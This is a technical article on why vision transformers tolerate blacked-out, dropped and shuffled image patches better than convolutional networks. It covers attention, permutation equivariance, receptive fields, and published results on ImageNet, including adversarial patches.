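# Vision transformers and convolutional networks on images with missing or shuffled patches

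## How the two kinds of network read an image, and how the tests damage it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by sliding small learned filters over neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. When researchers black out or shuffle many of the patches, ViTs still classify the images correctly far more often than the CNNs they were first compared with. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) saw this as a strength that could help cars and robots recognise partly hidden objects. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) saw it as a defect. They reasoned that, because people could not recognise most of the altered images, a ViT that still classified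 them correctly must be using features other than the ones that let people recognise the object. They argued that these features fail when the test images differ from the training images.

### Convolution and the receptive field

A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3 for each colour channel. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into an output map. It then moves the filter along by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats. The weights are the same at every location, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge is, and if the edge moves, the response moves with it. This property is called translation equivariance. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ViT, lists it among the assumptions about images built into every layer of a CNN, along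 with locality, which means that each output depends only on a small region of that layer's input.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its value. In a CNN, the filter size, the stride and the preceding layers completely determine the receptive field (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023, *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*). With 3 by 3 filters and a stride of one, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. Larger strides make the field grow faster, but units in early layers still cover only a small part of the image. A CNN can therefore combine a dog's ear with its tail only in later layers, from local features computed earlier.

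### From patches to a prediction

The usual input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A ViT with 16-pixel patches cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches that don't overlap. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to produce a vector, which is the patch's token.

Nothing in the token records where the patch lay. The network therefore adds a position embedding to it, a learned vector that belongs to one place in the grid. At the start of training these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the network has to learn all spatial relations from scratch. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the 196 others. With xᵢ for the flattened pixels of patch i, E for the learned matrix and P for the table of position embeddings, the input to the first layer is

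z₀ = [class token; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₁₉₆E] + P

Self-attention does the rest of the spatial work. From each token the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, using learned matrices. To update one token, it takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of every token, divides by √d (d is the length of the vectors), and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

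Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The base-sized ViT runs twelve of these attention calculations in parallel in each of its twelve layers. After each round of attention, a small network processes every token separately. Attention weights depend on the content of the image, whereas a trained convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. Attention also lets a token draw on any part of the image from the first layer on. After the last layer, the prediction head, which is a linear layer in the simplest version, converts the class token alone into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

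### ImageNet and the networks that recur

Nearly all the comparisons use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. Random guessing would score 0.1%, so a network that falls to that level on damaged images is doing no better than chance.

Five networks, or families of networks, come up again and again:

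- ResNet-50 is a CNN with about 25 million weights and the standard baseline. It reaches 76.2% on undamaged ImageNet images.
- ConvNeXt is a more recent CNN. Its first layer works on non-overlapping patches, much as a ViT does, but everything after that is still convolution.
- ViT is the original design. In a name like ViT-B/16 the letter gives the size (B for Base, 86 million weights) and the number gives the side of a patch in pixels.
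- DeiT has the same architecture as ViT and a different training recipe. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, designed it so that ImageNet alone would suffice as training data. The small version, DeiT-S, has 22 million weights and scores 79.8%, and it is the usual partner for ResNet-50.
- Swin is a transformer that confines attention to local windows. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, start from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, shift the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and merge neighbouring patches as the network deepens.

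Swin fits the general description of a ViT only loosely. Its windows hold 7 by 7 patches, so attention in the first layer spans 28 by 28 pixels rather than the whole image. It has no class token and averages all its tokens at the end. Instead of using position embeddings, it adds a learned number to each attention score based on the offset between the two patches. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of ViTs partly to image-wide attention in early layers, but they test this idea on Swin, which lacks it. Comparing Swin with ConvNeXt still compares attention with convolution, but image-wide attention in the first layers cannot explain any difference between them.

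### Black squares, missing tokens, foreign patches and shuffled ones

The commonest test paints patches black. Naseer and colleagues named their version PatchDrop. They choose some of an image's patches, set every pixel in them to zero, and check whether the network's top class is still the right one. The information loss is the number of dropped patches divided by the total, so dropping 100 of 196 patches loses 51% of the image. (Loss of area would be a more exact name. Ten patches of blue sky tell a network little more than one does.)

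PatchDrop has three variants. The random variant removes patches at random, and Naseer and colleagues averaged the accuracy over five runs. The salient variant removes the patches with the most foreground, and the non-salient variant removes those with the least. The researchers ranked the patches using the attention of DINO, a ViT trained without labels whose attention tends to focus on the main object. Percentages in these two variants refer to foreground information rather than area, since half of the foreground information may be in a tenth of the pixels.

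PatchDrop gives both kinds of network a full-sized image with black squares in it. If it blacks out 100 of 196 patches, the ViT still receives 196 patch tokens, 100 of which encode black. Token dropping, which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, leaves those 100 tokens out of the ViT's computation. The ViT then processes only the other 96 patch tokens and the class token, and each remaining patch keeps the position embedding for its original location.

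A CNN cannot discard patches as a ViT can, because its sliding filter needs a value at every pixel. Experimenters have to fill the hole with black, noise, a flat colour or a blurred copy of the region, and Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for treating any of these fillers as neutral. They use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the filler rather than by the loss of what it covers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also distinguishes masking pixels from discarding tokens, and gives examples in which a ViT classifies the reduced image correctly while ResNet-50 assigns the masked image to a plausible but wrong class.

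Naseer and colleagues blackened pixels for both kinds of network. In their main comparison, Jain and colleagues blackened pixels for ResNet-50 but dropped tokens for the ViT, so the type of damage changed along with the architecture. This suited their purpose, which was to remove content from each network's input as cleanly as possible, but it means that their figures and PatchDrop figures do not measure the same thing.

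Black squares are also a poor imitation of a real obstruction, which has a shape and a texture of its own. Lee and colleagues therefore fill the chosen squares with out-of-context patches, taken from another image. If m is a mask with the value 1 on the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, the test image is

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x_A + m ⊙ x_B

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the correct answer is still the label of x_A. Lee and colleagues keep the term information loss for the share of replaced patches. The test is harsher than the name suggests, because the inserted patches may contain positive evidence for a wrong class.

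To shuffle an image, the experimenter cuts it into a grid and puts all the squares back in random order, so no pixels are removed. Grid size is the number of squares, so a larger grid size means smaller pieces. A 2 by 2 grid yields four quarters, 112 pixels on a side, so a whole head or wheel may stay intact. A 14 by 14 grid yields 196 pieces, 16 pixels on a side, and most objects are then hard to make out. These pieces match the patches of a standard ViT, so shuffling them changes the position of each patch but not the content of any token. Qin and colleagues point out that their shuffle is equivalent to shuffling the position embeddings. The pieces of an 8 by 8 grid are 28 pixels wide, so their borders cut through the ViT's patches and the shuffle changes what the tokens contain.

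Patches can also be blacked out on grids of different sizes. Naseer and colleagues repeated PatchDrop with coarser and finer grids, with masks slightly offset from the ViT's patches, and with single pixels dropped instead of patches, to check whether the alignment of mask and patch favoured the ViTs. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, always made their squares a whole multiple of the ViT's patch size, so that the content of each patch survived. They also added two transformations related to the shuffle. Patch-based rotation turns each patch independently by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Patch-based infill overwrites the centre of the image with patches from its border. In an image of 384 by 384 pixels, which has 24 by 24 patches, a replacement rate of 0.25 overwrites the central block of 12 by 12 patches.

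All these tests score the network against the label of the undamaged picture. Hardly anyone would object to that when a few black squares cover parts of a dog, but "dog" is much less obviously the right answer when the picture has been cut into 196 pieces and shuffled. Much of the disagreement between Naseer and Qin is about whether a high score on such an image is desirable.

### Damage during training

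Some networks have already been trained on images with this sort of damage through data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. Three standard methods mix or remove image content. Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Random erasing overwrites a randomly placed rectangle with meaningless values and leaves the label unchanged.

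Some training methods closely resemble the tests, and one has itself been used as a test. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared a ViT with a large ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet images, using Cutout to mask random squares at four levels from 5% to 50%. Other researchers had proposed Cutout as a way to regularise training, which means keeping a network from fitting its training images too closely.

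DeiT's recipe includes Mixup, CutMix and random erasing, the last with a probability of 0.25. The original recipe for ViT-B had none of them. Touvron and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on ImageNet depends heavily on such augmentation. Without Mixup and CutMix, their base model's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. Naseer and colleagues list their ResNet-50 among the models trained without augmentation. The most quoted comparison in this literature, DeiT-S against ResNet-50, therefore matches the networks in size but not in training, since only DeiT-S learned from images with regions pasted from other images or erased.

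### Test sets that differ from the training images

Besides tolerance of missing patches, "robustness" can mean accuracy under distribution shift, when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Researchers measure this accuracy with three variants of ImageNet.

ImageNet-C contains ordinary ImageNet pictures after algorithmic corruption. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, describe 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75. Qin and colleagues count 19 types. ImageNet-R consists of renditions of the classes, such as cartoons, paintings and embroidery, which mostly lack the texture of the real object. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs. Its makers used a trained ResNet-50 to help find ones that fool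 a classifier. Bhojanapalli and colleagues warn that this selection may make the set harder for ResNets by design, so it may explain part of a ViT's lead over a ResNet on ImageNet-A.

These sets are hard for ViTs too. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone scored 77.6% on the ordinary validation images, 50.8% on ImageNet-C, 20.3% on ImageNet-R and 6.7% on ImageNet-A. Which architecture is more accurate can depend on the amount of training data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs were less accurate than ResNets of comparable size on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R when both were pre-trained on ImageNet alone. When both were pre-trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of some 300 million images, the ViTs were more accurate.

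## What the designs alone imply about missing and moved patches

Some effects of removing or moving patches follow from the two designs, whatever weights training produces. A ViT without position embeddings is unaffected by the order of its patches, and any ViT can run on fewer of them. A CNN's filters span the borders of missing or moved patches, so its first layer already mixes real image content with artificial edges.

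### Shuffling tokens that carry no position

Leave the position embeddings out for now and write the tokens as the rows of a matrix X. A permutation matrix Π has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else. The product ΠX contains the same rows as X in a new order, and ΠᵀΠ = I, because Πᵀ undoes the shuffle. Self-attention then satisfies

Attn(ΠX) = Π Attn(X)

In words, if the tokens go in shuffled, the same outputs come out, shuffled in the same way. Mathematicians call this permutation equivariance. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) sets out the proof, which takes four steps:

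1. Each token's query, key and value depend on that token alone, so Q, K and V become ΠQ, ΠK and ΠV.
2. The table of scores QKᵀ becomes ΠQKᵀΠᵀ, which holds the same numbers with its rows and columns reordered.
3. Softmax handles one row at a time, and the order of the entries within a row makes no difference to the weight each one gets. The table of weights A therefore becomes ΠAΠᵀ.
4. Multiplying by the values gives ΠAΠᵀΠV = ΠAV, which is the old output in the new order.

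The other parts of a layer (normalisation, the small network after attention, and the steps that add a block's input back to its output) treat each token separately, so they preserve the property. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves this for attention combined with the small network, and *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) proves it for the complete encoder block. A stack of such blocks also has the property.

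In a ViT without position embeddings, shuffling the patches moves each patch's output along with it, unchanged. The class token stays in first place, and its output doesn't change either. The prediction head uses only the class token's output, so the model gives the same prediction, right or wrong, for an image and any shuffle of its patches. It cannot tell a face from the same patches with the eyes below the mouth. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a ViT-B trained without position embeddings still scored 81.2% on unshuffled ImageNet photographs, against 82.8% with learned ones.

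The symmetry holds only for whole patches. The matrix that turns a patch into a token has separate weights for each of the 256 pixel positions, so rearranging pixels inside a patch changes the token. The same study trained and tested ViT-B on images whose pixels had been moved, using one fixed rearrangement for every image. Accuracy fell to 57.6% when nearly all the pixels had moved. A ViT seems able to do without the arrangement of the patches, but it depends heavily on having neighbouring pixels together in one token.

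### What position embeddings change

A standard ViT adds a table of position embeddings, P, to its tokens. When the patches move and the table stays where it is, the input becomes

ΠX + P = Π(X + ΠᵀP)

The outer Π only reorders the rows, which does not affect the class token's output. The remaining factor, X + ΠᵀP, is the original image with its position embeddings assigned to the wrong patches. The network therefore still receives the content of every patch, but with false information about where each one was.

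How much harm the false information does depends on training. Let tᵢ be the token of patch i before the network adds the position embedding pᵢ, and let M be the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix. Ignoring normalisation and the division by √d, the first-layer score between patches i and j is

(tᵢ + pᵢ) M (tⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = tᵢMtⱼᵀ + tᵢMpⱼᵀ + pᵢMtⱼᵀ + pᵢMpⱼᵀ

The first term compares the content of the two patches, so shuffling doesn't change it. The other three involve at least one position. The design doesn't determine which terms matter most after training. If the first term dominates, shuffling barely changes attention. If a network relies on the last term, for instance to make each patch attend to its left-hand neighbour, shuffling redirects that attention to an unrelated part of the image.

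A patch's place in the picture is different from its place in the list of tokens. In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained ViTs with the patches listed in one of six orders, such as row by row, column by column or in a spiral. Accuracy on ImageNet was about 37.5% with every order. Each network's order stayed the same throughout, so the network could learn embeddings that fitted it. The result illustrates equivariance but does not test how shuffling patches affects a trained ViT.

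Kutscher and colleagues also show that a transformer can lose the symmetry if it restricts attention to a fixed neighbourhood in the list, because a shuffle then changes which tokens can exchange information. It can also lose the symmetry if the score depends on the offset between two tokens. In their tests, switching from row-by-row order to a spiral lowered the accuracy of Transformer-XL, which uses such offsets, by 6.43%. Swin has both local windows and offset-based scores, so the derivation above does not apply to it.

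### An absent token and a black patch

Removing a patch's token altogether has a simple effect on attention. Softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

When a token is removed, its term disappears from the total and the other weights grow in proportion. Suppose one token attends to four tokens with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the second, the remaining weights add up to 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, which sum to one and keep the same ratios as before.

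The output of the attention step moves by an amount that is just as easy to work out. If the old output was o, and the missing token had weight a and value v, the new output is

o′ = o + [a / (1 − a)] (o − v)

With a = 0.2, the output moves away from v by a quarter of the distance between them. Losing one of many similar patches of sky therefore changes the output very little, because that patch's value was already close to the average, but losing the only patch with an eye in it may change the output a lot.

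These calculations hold the other attention scores fixed. This is exact in the first layer, where each token's query and key depend only on that token. From the second layer on, the altered attention has already changed the remaining tokens, so their scores change too.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, set the attention scores of unwanted tokens to a large negative number before the softmax. The exponential of such a number is practically zero, so this has the same effect as deleting the tokens, as Jain and colleagues do. Covert and colleagues mask the tokens in every attention layer, because a token masked in only one layer could still influence other tokens in the rest.

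A black patch keeps its token. If its pixel values are all zero, multiplying them by the learned matrix gives zero, so the token is just the position embedding, plus a learned constant called a bias in some implementations. The equation in Dosovitskiy and colleagues omits the bias. Image pipelines usually rescale colours before they reach the network. If the blackening comes before this step, the pixels arrive as some other constant, but all black patches still share the same content. The ViT normalises each token before the attention step, so a black patch's token reaches that step at the usual scale even if its vector was short.

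The black token therefore gets a share of attention like any other. If 100 of 196 patches are black and the network gives every patch the same score, 51% of the attention paid to patches goes to black ones. If the network has learned to give each black patch a tenth of the weight of a visible one, their share falls to about 9%. The share can't reach zero, because softmax weights are always positive. A black patch does as little harm as an absent one only if the network has learned to give it a very low score, or a value that later layers can disregard.

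Trained ViTs do seem to learn to discount blacked-out patches, though not completely. In the attention maps that Naseer and colleagues computed for DeiT-B, early layers attended to the whole image, including the black regions, while later layers attended mostly to what was still visible. But Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens changed a ViT-S's predictions less than blackening pixels did.

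### Filters that straddle a boundary

The vision transformer turns patches into tokens with a convolution whose filter is 16 pixels wide and has a stride of 16. Because the stride equals the width, the filter's windows never overlap. If the mask or shuffle follows the same grid, each window covers exactly one square and contains no artificial edge.

About 39% of the windows in ResNet-50's first layer fit inside a single 16 × 16-pixel patch. The layer's filter is 7 pixels wide, with a stride of 2 and a padding of three zeros on each side of the image. Counting image pixels from zero, its windows begin at odd-numbered pixels along each axis. Within a patch, a window fits if it begins at pixel 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and crosses the border if it begins at 11, 13 or 15. It therefore fits at five of eight starting points along each axis, and the share in two dimensions is 5/8 × 5/8.

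Even a CNN's first layer partly tolerates an aligned shuffle. The 39% of windows that fit inside a patch give the same responses as before, and these responses move with the patch because the patch width of 16 pixels is a multiple of the stride. The other 61% cross a boundary. For about 3% of all windows, this is only the outer edge of the image, which is padded with or without a shuffle. The rest cover parts of two or four patches, which come from different places in the picture after a shuffle.

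A filter with one row of weights, −1, 0 and 1, gives 0 on a uniform grey area with brightness 0.5. Where the grey meets a black square, it gives 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which side is black. A filter of this sort can help find the outline of a dog, but it will also trace the outline of every black square. This is one plausible source of missingness bias.

Suppose a mask blackens half the patches at random. About a third of ResNet-50's first-layer windows then cover only original pixels, about a third cover only black pixels, and the rest cover both. If the mask aligns with the ViT's patches, half the ViT's tokens hold an intact patch and the other half hold a black one.

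Later layers spread the disturbance. After the first convolution and the pooling layer that follows it, a unit in ResNet-50 has a receptive field 11 pixels wide. Three more 3 by 3 convolutions in the first of the network's four stages widen this to 35 pixels. A window of that width cannot fit inside a 16-pixel patch, or even inside two side by side, so by the end of the first stage every unit's field contains boundaries. By the end of the third stage, the field is wider than the image. (The receptive field counts any influence, however slight, so this does not tell us how strongly a given edge affects a given unit.)

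ConvNeXt's filters cross patch boundaries only after the first layer. The first layer reads 4 by 4 pixel squares, which fit evenly into 16-pixel patches. The next filter spans 7 by 7 of the resulting outputs, or 28 pixels on a side, so it must cross a boundary.

Attention also spreads disturbances, and does so faster than convolution, because a token from a blacked-out patch can affect every other token from the first layer on. But a trained ViT can give such tokens little weight. A convolutional filter applies the same weights whatever its input, so any correction has to come from later layers.

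This account fits an experiment in which Naseer and colleagues set random features inside a ResNet-50 to zero, instead of pixels in the image. Accuracy was 0.14% when they zeroed 25% of the features at the entrance to the first stage, but still 73.57% when they zeroed 75% just before the final averaging step. The averaging treats all locations alike, and no convolutions remain after it to spread the damage. Scattered zeros are a different kind of damage from black squares, so the experiment supports the general point about early and late layers more than any prediction about PatchDrop.

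### Where the argument stops

All this depends on the mask lining up with the ViT's patches. If it cuts through them, some tokens contain artificial edges as well, which is why Naseer and colleagues also tried offset and pixel-level masks. When tokens are dropped, the network can still process the rest, but it may never have been trained on incomplete sets. Covert and colleagues warn that its predictions may then be unreliable, and recommend training or fine-tuning with randomly masked patches.

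The algebra also doesn't imply that a standard ViT, which has position embeddings, is unaffected by shuffling. In *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) moved about 15% of an image's patches and measured how often the network's top class stayed the same. A DeiT-S without position embeddings kept all its predictions, as the derivation requires, while the ordinary DeiT-S kept 64.3%. Swin-T, the smallest Swin, kept 41.5%, compared with 51.5% for the convolutional ResNet-50, so a transformer's predictions are evidently not always more stable than a convolutional network's.

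CNNs can learn to tolerate missing and moved patches. Their filters will pick up artificial edges however they are trained, but later layers can learn to ignore these edges if the training images contain them. When Ren and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on partly shuffled images, the share of predictions it kept rose from 51.5% to 69.3%, higher than the ordinary DeiT-S. Its accuracy on intact images did not fall.

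## Tests on trained networks: removing patches

Naseer and colleagues ran PatchDrop on networks already trained on ImageNet, using all 50,000 validation images. On intact images, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by less than four percentage points. With a random half of the patches blacked out, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, no better than guessing.

### Half the picture black

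The researchers first tested several CNNs and found that ResNet-50 was a strong baseline. They compared it with three families of transformer: ViT, DeiT and T2T, a variant that builds its tokens by merging neighbouring ones in stages. All three did far better than ResNet-50. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on intact images to 75.5% at 50% information loss, and was still 37% at 90%, when only 20 of the 196 patches are left.

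Setting pixels to zero makes the masked squares black if the masking comes before the pipeline rescales the colours, and the mean colour if it comes after, since the rescaling usually subtracts the average ImageNet colour. In the code that Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues released, the masking comes first, so the squares are black. With the standard ImageNet statistics, they reach the network as roughly −2.1 in red, −2.0 in green and −1.8 in blue, the lowest values a pixel can have. Squares of the mean colour would have reached it as zeros, the same value that pads the edge of the image in ResNet-50's first layer. Black is therefore a less neutral filler for a CNN than the mean colour would be.

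The salient and non-salient variants select patches using the attention of a single head in DINO, another ViT, so the "foreground" may not match the outline a person would draw. In the code, the two masks at the 50% level are exact complements. One blacks out the patches that receive the top half of the attention, and the other blacks out the rest, which may be a much larger area. DeiT-B classified about seven in ten images correctly from either part alone, scoring 68.1% with one mask and 71.3% with the other. The caption that gives these figures mixes up foreground and background, so it isn't clear which score belongs to which mask.

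Naseer and colleagues also measured how far the damage changed each network's final features. For ResNet-50 they took the features just before the last layer, and for the transformers the class token from the last block. They standardised each set of values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving û for the original image and v̂ for the occluded one, and computed

corr(u, v) = (1/n) Σ ûᵢv̂ᵢ

A correlation of 1 means that the features rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The averages over the validation set were as follows. (TnT-S is a transformer that also applies attention inside each patch.)

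| Network | 25% dropped | 50% dropped | 75% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| TnT-S | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

DeiT-B's features changed less when it lost three-quarters of the image than ResNet-50's did when it lost one quarter. The pattern held across 12 broad groups of classes, including ones with small objects such as insects. If a network's predictions are no better than guesses, its features must no longer resemble those from the full image, so ResNet-50's low feature similarity with half the image removed mostly repeats the accuracy result. It doesn't show where in the network the failure occurred.

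### Masks that ignore the ViT's grid

When the default mask removes 50% of an image, it leaves half of a standard ViT's tokens untouched, which could explain the whole gap. Naseer and colleagues therefore varied the mask.

They first changed the size of the squares. The ViTs did especially well on a 7 by 7 grid, where each square is 32 pixels wide and covers exactly four ViT patches. The squares are 28 pixels wide on an 8 by 8 grid and 14 on a 16 by 16 grid, and neither size lines up with the patches. On the 16 by 16 grid, every ViT patch overlaps four squares. If half the squares are black, the probability that none of those four is black is about 1/2⁴, so only about one token in sixteen is intact.

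They then kept the 16-pixel squares and shifted the mask by 8 pixels in both directions, which has the same effect on the tokens. The code leaves an 8-pixel strip visible along the top and left edges, so a nominal loss of 50% is really about 46%. Finally, they blacked out single pixels, which at 50% loss leaves almost no ViT patch intact.

The transformers were generally much more accurate than ResNet-50 in all these tests. Grid alignment can't be the only cause of the gap, because the gap persists when almost every token is damaged. But alignment does help the ViTs. The researchers note that the trend is more prominent when the squares match the patches, and with half the image removed, accuracy was generally lower when the missing parts were single pixels than when they were squares.

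ViT-L, which has over 300 million weights, was otherwise the most accurate model at 50% loss, but its accuracy dropped markedly with the 14-pixel squares and with the shifted mask. Naseer and colleagues suspect that the cause is its size or its training, which lacked the heavy augmentation used for the DeiT models.

The gap narrowed considerably on the coarsest grid, 4 by 4, where each square is 56 pixels wide. The researchers' explanation is that large blocks often hide every clue to the object, so neither kind of network can identify it. Large blocks may also disrupt a CNN less because they create less artificial edge. A 4 by 4 grid has 3 internal lines in each direction and a 14 by 14 grid has 13, so random masks that remove the same share of the image create less than a quarter as much edge on the coarser grid.

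All of these masks are black, and every test uses the same ResNet-50, so the controls test the effect of the grid but not of the filler or the training recipe.

### Other networks and other kinds of damage

All three Swin models that Naseer and colleagues tested were much more accurate than ResNet-50 under every variant of PatchDrop. Swin has no class token, so a transformer doesn't need one to tolerate missing patches. The team also tested three versions of RegNetY, a stronger CNN than ResNet-50. These held up somewhat better than ResNet-50, but their accuracy declined in much the same way. DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT, beat all three, though it has about a fifth as many weights as ResNet-50.

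The same paper also compares networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose images have the textures of paintings. The DeiT models and ResNet-50 were both trained without the usual augmentation, because the augmentation made DeiT training unstable on these images. The DeiT models still tolerated missing patches better than ResNet-50. This is some evidence that CutMix and random erasing don't account for the entire gap, though the training recipes may have differed in other ways.

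Naseer and colleagues also set features to zero inside the transformers, as they did with ResNet-50. Zeroing a quarter of the features entering DeiT-B's first block cut its accuracy to 57.4%, and doing so at the other blocks they tested gave between 48.5% and 62.0%. DeiT-B lost far more accuracy this way than it did when half the picture was removed. ViT-L kept at least 73% accuracy wherever they zeroed a quarter of the features. The researchers caution that comparing these figures with ResNet-50's means little because the architectures are so different. The results do show that a ViT's tolerance of black patches doesn't extend to all missing information. A black patch affects only one token at the start, while scattered zeros can damage every token at once.

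In the last control, the experimenters kept the whole image but shrank it to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black frame of the usual size. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% over the four corners and ResNet-50 5.4%. DeiT-B scored about 69%, and even DeiT-T scored about 51%.

Naseer and colleagues conclude that ViTs can use information wherever it is in the image, but position barely affected ResNet-50 either, as its four scores ranged from 4.9% to 5.7%. The smaller object, the black surround or both lowered its scores. The black covers two-thirds of the frame, and ResNet-50 averages its final features over all locations, so the features of the empty background probably outweighed those of the object. The test also doesn't show whether grid alignment matters, because a picture 128 pixels wide in a corner fills exactly 8 by 8 ViT patches.

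### A receptive field that adapts to content

Naseer and colleagues attribute the results to what they call a dynamic receptive field, meaning that a ViT can shift weight from black patches to visible ones because attention depends on content. Their direct evidence is attention maps from DeiT-B, which show later layers concentrating on the visible patches.

The maps show that attention changes with the mask. They average over the whole validation set with one fixed mask, so a few unusual images can't account for the change. It is much harder to show that this shift is why the predictions remain accurate, for two reasons.

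A patch's contribution depends on the size of its value vector as well as its attention weight, so a patch with a large weight can still add almost nothing. Tokens also mix as they pass through the network. By the tenth layer, the token at a black location contains information from visible patches, and the token at a visible location may contain traces of black ones. High attention to a location late in the network is therefore not the same as high attention to the pixels originally there.

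The other difficulty is that the maps show where the network attends, but not whether adaptive attention causes the robustness. Testing that would require changing the attention, for instance by fixing the attention weights at their values for the intact image, and checking whether accuracy falls sharply. A comparison with networks that lack attention would also help, provided they were trained in the same way.

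### Corrupted patches and adversarial ones

Gu, Tresp and Qin came closer to that kind of test in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2022). They trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S, and ResNet-18 with the same recipe as DeiT-T. The networks in each pair also matched in size and approximate accuracy. The researchers damaged patches in two ways instead of removing them.

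The first was natural corruption. They took 10,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly and applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at full strength, to randomly chosen patches. The second was an adversarial attack, which fills a patch with random noise and then uses the network's gradients to adjust the pixels, over up to 10,000 steps, to make the correct class less likely. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of originally correct images that the network now gets wrong.

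| Damaged patches (of 196) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

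DeiT withstood natural corruption better than ResNet-50 in every row. But with about half the patches corrupted, ResNet-50 failed on only 18% of the images, whereas in PatchDrop it failed completely. Both the damage and the training differed from those used by Naseer and colleagues, so this comparison can't show which of the two explains ResNet-50's better result here.

Against adversarial patches the order reversed. A single patch, about 0.5% of the image, fooled DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50.

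Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A patch of fog or noise receives little attention weight, so the network mostly ignores it. But an attacker who can choose the pixels freely can make a patch receive a lot of weight, and because every token attends to every patch, it then affects the whole image at once.

The evidence for the adversarial half is fairly good, because they intervened. They divided the attention scores by a temperature T slightly above 1 before the softmax:

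αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ/T)

This flattens the weights. If one of 197 tokens has a score 8 points above the others, which are all equal, it gets 94% of the attention with T = 1 and 71% with T = 1.3. This smoothing made the DeiT models harder to fool and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images by much. MLP-Mixer, which combines the same kind of patches using fixed learned weights instead of attention, had a fooling rate of 31%, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin was about as hard to fool as the CNNs, and Gu and colleagues suggest that its local windows stop one patch from dominating.

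Alignment also affects how well the attack works. When the attackers placed the patch at random, so that it could straddle several ViT patches, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still higher than the rate for ResNet-50.

Gu and colleagues support their argument about natural corruption mainly with pictures. They acknowledge that they had no fair tool for comparing the two kinds of network on such images. They drew attention maps for DeiT with one method and feature maps for ResNet with another. In these pictures, DeiT attends less to corrupted patches that cover the object, while ResNet appears to respond to them as it does to other patches.

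The fooling rates offer some independent support. If DeiT does well by shifting its attention to clean patches, its advantage should shrink when none are left. For the larger pair, the gap grows from 2 points with 32 corrupted patches to 21 with 160, then falls to 11 when all 196 are corrupted. The gap for the smaller pair also rises and then falls.

### Later runs on newer networks

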